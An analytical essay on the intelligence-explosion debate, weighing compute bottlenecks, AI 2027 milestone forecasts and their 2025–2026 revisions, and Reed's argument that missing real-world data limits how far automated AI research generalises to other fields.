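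Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. A wrong assumption wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

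Whitfill and Wu also worked out what an explosion requires at each elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, it is enough for r to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research must exceed 1. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

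Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is labour's share, r must be above 3 in the middle case. Eth and Davidson's range for r was 1 to 4 before they allowed for fixed hardware, and multiplying it by a third would shrink it to about 0.3 to 1.3.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson answered the argument from manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a very long extrapolation. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's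 best instead of its median, and the middle answer was six times.

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only as a way to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest models, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer near-full-size experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

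That is a good argument against a strict limit on full-size experiments. It doesn't show that they are unimportant, because the number of researchers and total computation both grew enormously over the same decade and may have compensated.

Davidson also argues that a company needs only one low-compute way to improve its AI, such as learning from smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, or improving the software around a finished model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the extreme example that enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and replace the chips altogether. That would be absurdly wasteful, but it shows that research labor can, in principle, substitute for compute to some extent.

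Davidson concludes that the elasticity in AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. If so, a limited supply of chips would do little to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might stop the later ones.

### How far software alone could go

A software-only explosion would end when software approached the limit set by the available chips. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. They expect that training the first systems able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so AI should have a lot of room to learn more efficiently.

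Even without an explosion, the gains could be large. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3 and the first doubling also took a month, the second would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

Training time is an obstacle to the faster of these two paths, because a large model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, it could train a model that is effectively ten times larger in a third of the time. This works only while training time can still be shortened.

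Fixed chips may also hold back software because some of the best algorithms may be useful only to a developer with enough computing power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that the efficiency of pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In their most extreme illustration, improving an algorithm beyond what the available computing power can support adds nothing, so a company that stopped adding chips could keep inventing better algorithms without getting a better model.

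This effect may be weaker than history suggests. Developers expected to have more chips each year, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that work at large scale rather than others. A company with millions of AI researchers and no new chips would instead have good reason to look for methods that work at small scale. Nobody knows how many good ones remain undiscovered.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training computation at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite the limits on compute. He calls the figures very tentative.

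### Chips, factories and power

AI could also speed up the supply of computation. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by how many feedback loops are running. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip technology. In the third, which Forethought calls a full-stack explosion, it also expands chip production.

A narrow AI researcher could improve software without any physical skill, and could do some of the work of improving chips. Engineers design chips on computers, and AlphaEvolve has already improved part of a circuit at Google. The returns to chip research also look high. Eth and Davidson estimate that between 2006 and 2022, the price of computation on graphics chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, though they think the figure may be too high. But a software change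 can go into use the same day, while a factory has to make a new chip before anyone can use it.

Chip manufacturing is much further out of reach. To make smaller or faster circuits, engineers have to try out materials and machines, and a system that can't handle equipment has to wait for people to do this and report back. Much of what these engineers know about keeping a production line working is unwritten, and an AI company can't easily record them in another company's factory. More compute also requires power stations, transmission lines and buildings, which take construction workers, permits and time.

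More chips would help even if chips didn't improve, and the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. An AI that excels only at AI research would benefit from that growth but couldn't speed it up much.

Burtsev treats infrastructure mainly as a limit on which models a company can run. In one simulation, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computation as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the supply is eight times what human-level AI needs when it arrives, the limit never affects the result, but if it is only twice as much, the limit delays superintelligence. Human-level AI is not delayed in either case. These figures are assumptions, and recent growth in chips has been far faster than he assumes. Local opposition could slow that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led American developers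 to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Money provides another feedback loop, which is weaker when a system's abilities are narrow. A more capable model earns more or attracts more investment, and the company spends the money on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already within AI companies, though investors still supply most of the money. If the new abilities had no economic value, this loop would vanish, leaving only the research loop. A system that could only improve AI would have no customers outside the industry, so its owners would have to fund more chips through investment or by having it build models that other people want to buy.

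## From better AI research to ability in other fields

A narrow AI researcher could help to pay for its own chips by building models that people outside the industry want to buy, but only if its skill is useful beyond AI. If the feedback loop works and each system builds a better AI researcher than itself, the successors might surpass people at medicine, military strategy and running companies, or they might only get better at AI research. Chalmers calls the second case, where one ability explodes and the others don't follow, a correlation obstacle. The AI systems can overcome it without knowing any medicine themselves, but they must be able to build systems that know it (in his notation, this ability, H′, must rise along with G, the AI research ability).

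### Learning from less data

People who expect the gains to spread mostly argue that a strong enough AI researcher would find much better ways of learning. Present models need an enormous amount of text to become competent, while a medical student becomes a doctor after reading a tiny fraction of that amount and seeing a limited number of patients. A method that needs far less data must therefore be possible, and a narrow AI researcher's work is to look for better learning methods. Once it found one, its successors could learn medicine from textbooks and a short period of supervised practice, then learn contract law or negotiation the same way.

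The comparison with a student is slightly imperfect, because the student starts with twenty years' experience of the world and an evolved brain. A model might need a lot of general data before it could learn a new job quickly. Leading models have already trained on such data, so this objection mainly applies to a system trained on almost nothing but code.

AI has made large gains in data efficiency before. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) cites the progress in game-playing programs from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned video games from about two hours of play each. But both programs could practise the game they were learning and see the score, which is not possible in most work.

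The reader who challenged Lambert in the comments on his 2025 Interconnects article used this idea to answer the worry that AI would struggle with messy real-world fields. The reader wrote that superhuman AI researchers could work out how to handle those fields, even if people would have needed a long time. Lambert replied that he didn't think the areas in which AI is improving lead to models with better logic, scientific reasoning or intuition. The reader thought this might be their main disagreement, and neither offered much evidence for their view.

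### How long AI 2027 allows for the step

Kokotajlo and Lifland did give a numerical estimate. Their forecast is part of the background research for *AI 2027*, the scenario Lambert was criticising, and it treats a superb AI researcher and an AI that is superb at everything as separate milestones. For each milestone, they estimated how long people working without AI would need to reach the next one with a fixed stock of chips, and how many times faster AI at that level would make the work. The dates in the table assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

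| Milestone | What the AI does better than the best people | Median date | Speed-up | Years of human-only work to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (with a 15 per cent chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, faster and cheaply | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All of AI research, by a very wide margin | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
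| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, by a very wide margin | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The bottom two rows cover the step from AI research to everything else. At 250 times normal speed, 95 years of work would take about four and a half months, and at 2,000 times it would take 17 days. If the speed-up rises smoothly from 250 to 2,000 times, the step takes 0.16 years, or about two months, which is the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. However, their median dates for the two milestones are five months apart, and in the scenario itself the step takes only one month.

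The five-month and two-month figures are compatible because each step has a small chance of taking decades or longer. With such long-tailed distributions, the median of the total is greater than the sum of the medians. The scenario's one month is shorter than both figures.

The 95-year figure comes from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people needed about ten years of research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and would need another five to match the best researcher there. Those five years multiply the total by 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best person as the best is above the typical one, so reaching it means multiplying the total by 1.5 two more times, which raises it from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

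They estimate that the last step is one and a half jumps of that size. The median inputs give about 80 years, and drawing the inputs at random raises the median to 95 years. The 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years, though they think the upper end is probably too high.

Only part of this last step involves breadth. Their first estimate for the step was 1.25 jumps. A bit less than one jump was for beating a whole profession, rather than one company's staff, by the required margin, and about half a jump was for doing so in every mental task instead of AI research alone. On their median figures, half a jump at that stage is about 30 years of human-only work. At the speeds in the table, an AI that had already mastered AI research would master all other mental tasks in six days to six weeks.

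They made this part so short because they think many of the skills of an AI that is extremely good at AI research will transfer to other fields, especially if its developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills. They state this judgement in one sentence, and they acknowledge that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuition.

Dividing 30 years by 250 also assumes that all of the work can go 250 times faster. If 5 per cent of it had to happen at normal speed, for example because patients take time to recover, the step would take about a year and a half. In reply to a similar objection about research, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that a better researcher chooses better experiments, and so learns more from each one and needs fewer. This is a partial answer here, because it would reduce the number of medical trials, but a trial that measures survival after five years would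 still take five years.

### The forecasters' revisions

In December 2025 the same forecasters and two colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which predicts slower progress than their earlier model. It focuses on research taste. In its median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in only 38 per cent of the simulations. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland estimates a 30 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance of doing so in under three.

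The link between AI research and other fields is still the least developed part of the argument. The forecasters call their translation from AI research ability to general ability very rough. They also added a milestone for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. To reach it, a system must be able to automate 95 per cent of American remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A system could therefore qualify by learning jobs it couldn't do at first.

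In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model again in August. It now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI models with each new algorithm, which makes the fastest explosions less likely. They judge that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead suspects there are other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months for the step from automated coding to top-expert ability.

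Lifland raises another problem when explaining why he expects automated coding later than the model predicts. The model assumes that improvements in data keep pace with improvements in algorithms. He guesses that correcting this would delay the forecast a bit, at least where artificial data are hard to rely on. The assumption is fairly reasonable for coding, since AI companies constantly produce code, but much less so for surgery or diplomacy.

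### Reed's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that data are the whole problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible. He denies that automated AI researchers, shut away in a data centre, would quickly produce it. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Skill at most tasks comes only from doing them.
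2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data that this practice would require.
3. More efficient learning won't help, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist at all.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't fill the gap.
5. So the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed bases the claim about practice on how uneven AI is. Models outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law, and they lose at noughts and crosses. He infers that models become good at whatever they have practised, rather than having a single general ability that rises as they improve. He also describes Mechanize, a company that makes practice tasks for AI developers, where one engineer spends a week on a task meant to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If training with rewards taught general skills,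 he would have expected AI companies to show this convincingly by now.

To show how much data is missing, he asks how good AI would be at coding, with today's talent and chips, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching the present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work lack data in the same way now. Plenty of text describes or gives advice on raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any of it records the steps people took. Code is the major exception because programs are themselves text, so the internet contains actual programs as well as writing about them.

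Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win, which he compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that any AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks an AI system could help design a better drone but couldn't do the whole job without talking to soldiers and watching prototypes crash.

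He has two arguments against simulation. One is that researchers who lack access to a skill can't tell whether they are improving it. He cites the gap between passing a software project's automated tests and satisfying its maintainers, and he expects the same problem in any field where a test stands in for actual performance. For example, if a new model did better than its predecessor on a test of how to become president, its maker still wouldn't know whether the new model could win an election.

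The other argument, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People's choices in a market reveal what they want, so some of the information about whether a product is good doesn't exist until it goes on sale. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game of space empires that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning every round, and within about five minutes his plan has almost nothing to do with what the other players are doing. He predicts that a superintelligence leaving its data centre after a year of improving itself would have much the same experience by the second round.

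Reed concludes that an isolated system could keep raising its test scores and appear to be approaching superintelligence while learning very little that works in the outside world.

### What the board games show

The Dominion example supports this argument less than it seems to. It shows that reading about a game is a poor way to learn to win it, but not that the practice is impossible to simulate. Dominion's rules are exact, so an AI researcher could write a simulator in an afternoon and have a model play itself millions of times, as AlphaZero did at chess.

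Twilight Imperium is harder because the outcome depends on how several people bargain and whom they attack. A model that had only played copies of itself might learn to beat them but play badly against people who think differently. Simulation is weakest at reproducing other people's behaviour, which is central to much of business, politics and war. Still, experienced players presumably win more often, although they can't predict their opponents either. Unpredictable opponents limit how well anyone can plan, but one player can still be much better than another, and a player with good general judgement can still learn quickly.

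Genewein and colleagues think that where good simulators exist, or AI coding assistants can write them, developers can produce more practice data just by using more computation. One of their examples is Adaptive Agent, a Google DeepMind system that practised on a very large number of automatically generated tasks, many of them involving other agents. The rules of its world were simple, and the difficulty came from the other agents' behaviour. This answers Reed for games, much of engineering and perhaps some kinds of strategy, but not for living bodies, because Genewein and colleagues themselves say that nobody can simulate new organisms precisely over long periods.

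### Could better learning make up for missing data?

The hope that AI researchers will find more efficient learning methods is a response to Reed's second and third steps. He replies that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. That is true, but there is usually some. Medicine has textbooks, journals and vast numbers of patient records with outcomes, though hospitals hold the records and AI companies mostly don't. People also learn most jobs from descriptions plus a modest amount of practice, so a model that learned as efficiently would need only a modest amount of practice data.

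Reed's estimate for coding depends heavily on how efficiently the AI learns. The low end of his guess is ten billion hours, or five million people working for a year, which no company could buy. But a person becomes a good programmer after perhaps 10,000 hours. A learning method a hundred times less efficient than a person would need a million hours, or 500 people working for a year, which AI companies could easily afford. His test therefore shows how hopeless the "no internet" position would be with today's methods, but a strong AI researcher might not be using them.

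He also doubts that algorithms have become much more efficient at learning, because most of the past gains seem to have come from better data. Patel and Han's experiments support him. But much of the improvement in data came from selecting and preparing existing text, which an AI system could also do inside a data centre. That would help in fields where useful text exists but is mixed in with worse text, though it wouldn't supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

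### Learning on the job

Another reply is that even if Reed's first four steps are right, his conclusion that wide deployment has to come before superintelligence doesn't follow. A talented new employee can learn an unfamiliar job in a few months. If an AI could keep learning while people use it (which researchers call continual learning), it could likewise be deployed without the skills for a job and acquire them quickly.

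Current models are poor at learning new jobs. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, Kokotajlo says continual learning and data efficiency seem to him the most plausible limits of current methods. He thinks human-level versions of both may be only a few years away but says he doesn't know. He also suspects that AI research could speed up dramatically without either, and that the faster research would soon produce them. This would be the clearest case of the narrow route, because AI that is poor at learning new jobs would first automate AI research and then use it to fix that weakness.

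Reed answers that the automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good continual-learning method from a bad one. He says an isolated data centre lacks such a set, which evolution had.

At least for knowledge, learning speed could be measured without contact with the outside world. Safety researchers who filtered dangerous biology or medicine out of a model's training text also created a way to test learning. Researchers can train a model without a subject, give it a limited amount of material on that subject, and measure how fast it catches up. Repeating this with history, chemistry, card games and tax law would produce a score for learning speed. Current models would probably do badly, judging by how poorly O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models relearned biology.

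Such a test would only partly substitute for real problems, because all the hidden subjects consist of text. A method that learns tax law quickly from documents might still be slow to learn from treating patients or trading shares. Reed's objection is strongest for skills like these, where the learner has to act, wait, and work out which of its actions mattered.

The wait for feedback would vary greatly between fields. An AI that reads X-rays can often learn within days whether it was right, and thousands of copies in different hospitals could see more cases in a month than a radiologist sees in a career. A business can test a price in a week, but it may take years to find out whether an acquisition was wise. Military strategy is hard to learn from experience because wars are rare, their details are often secret, and the enemy adapts. So even with excellent learning methods, AI would probably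 surpass people at diagnosis long before it surpassed them at strategy.

### Data from customers

The reply closest to Reed's view accepts all five of his steps and disputes only how slow the last one is. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with millions or billions of regular users can collect a great deal of new data from their exchanges with its models, use extra computation to improve the answers, and train the next model on the result. They count this process itself as a form of recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that learning from a fleet of working agents might compensate for learning inefficiently from each one.

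Reed acknowledges in a footnote that companies could get data in other ways. Anthropic, for example, could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. But he argues that this would be expensive, and that the pace of the explosion would then depend on how quickly the company could operate in the real economy. He also cites researcher Herbie Bradley's suggestion that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes some over, in which case a company would have to stay involved to find out what to automate next.

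On this view, the disagreement is about how many years it will take, not whether it will happen. The view also makes organisations with good records of some real-world activity more important, because even the best AI researcher can't invent those records. Reed therefore advises these organisations to bargain hard, as he says Ukraine is doing. He also thinks AI companies may try to take over industries one at a time.

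If Reed is right, a narrow explosion would yield AI that is far better at software, mathematics and other work where feedback is quick and easy to get, and that improves in other fields as customers give it access. Better AI research would still help indirectly in those fields, because customers would give access sooner to AI that learned faster. For example, a company that needed records from only ten hospitals would get them much sooner than one that needed records from ten thousand.

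Records of what doctors and managers have done could be enough to teach a model to match the good ones, but to do much better, it would have to try things that nobody has tried and see what happened. The *AI 2027* definition of superintelligence requires an AI to outperform the best professional by twice as much as the best outperforms the typical one. Many fields have no examples of work at that level for a model to learn from.

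### Does intelligence need a body?

An older objection comes from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who argued in a commentary on Chalmers's 2010 paper that intelligence depends on having a body in an environment, not only on processing information. On this view, a mind with no physical contact with the world can't develop real intelligence, however fast it computes. He also suggested that an AI without values would lack direction, and that this would make an intelligence explosion slow down and level off.

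Chalmers replied to Heylighen in 2012. If embodiment is crucial, he wrote, designers can build it in, and his argument applies just as well to an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems. Designers could also simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing resources but wouldn't affect the argument. He also noted that Heylighen's only reason for expecting an AI to lack values was that values need a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

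Chalmers's reply answers the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it is less helpful for a narrow AI researcher, which by definition has no body. Somebody would have to provide a body or a good enough simulated world. In the same reply, Chalmers allowed an extra century for embodiment and contact with the environment when estimating how long it would take to simulate a human brain. That is a cautious guess from 2012, not a forecast about robots, but it shows that his reply was hardly meant to support an explosion that takes months.

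Genewein and colleagues describe a more specific version of the worry, formulated by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from concepts that people have already extracted from the world and put into words. They argue that a model trained on an equally large amount of text from before Newton's time would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Getting new concepts from raw observation and testing them against reality happens at the speed of the experiments. They call this the embodied bottleneck and present it as an open question.

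The thought experiment is plausible but hard to assess, because no human of that period arrived at relativity from the same books either. It is also about discovering new science, not doing existing jobs well. An AI that had to rely on human concepts could still learn to practise medicine as people understand it now, and many copies working together might perform much better than any single doctor.

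### Evidence on how far skills transfer

Since 2024, companies have focused reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, so if skills transfer easily, other abilities should have improved too. To some extent they have, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the rise in general capability from GPT-4o to o3. But the index used to measure that rise includes a lot of mathematics and coding, and companies also train on other subjects, so the rise doesn't show how much training on code improved other abilities.

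Progress in 2026 has been very uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports much faster progress on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of the year AI will succeed half the time at some such tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It also nearly doubles its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 per cent. The gap between these two forecasts suggests that, even within software, what a model learns from easily scored tasks carries over slowly to harder-to-score ones.

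Reed reports that when an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on whether reward training generalises, Amodei kept comparing it with the early days of pretraining. Mechanize seems to hold the same view. Language models began to generalise well once their training text was broad enough, so reward training might too once the practice tasks are varied enough. Reed finds the analogy weak. If it's right, it supports practising on a broad range of tasks, but gives no reason to expect a system that practises only AI research to become good at anything else.
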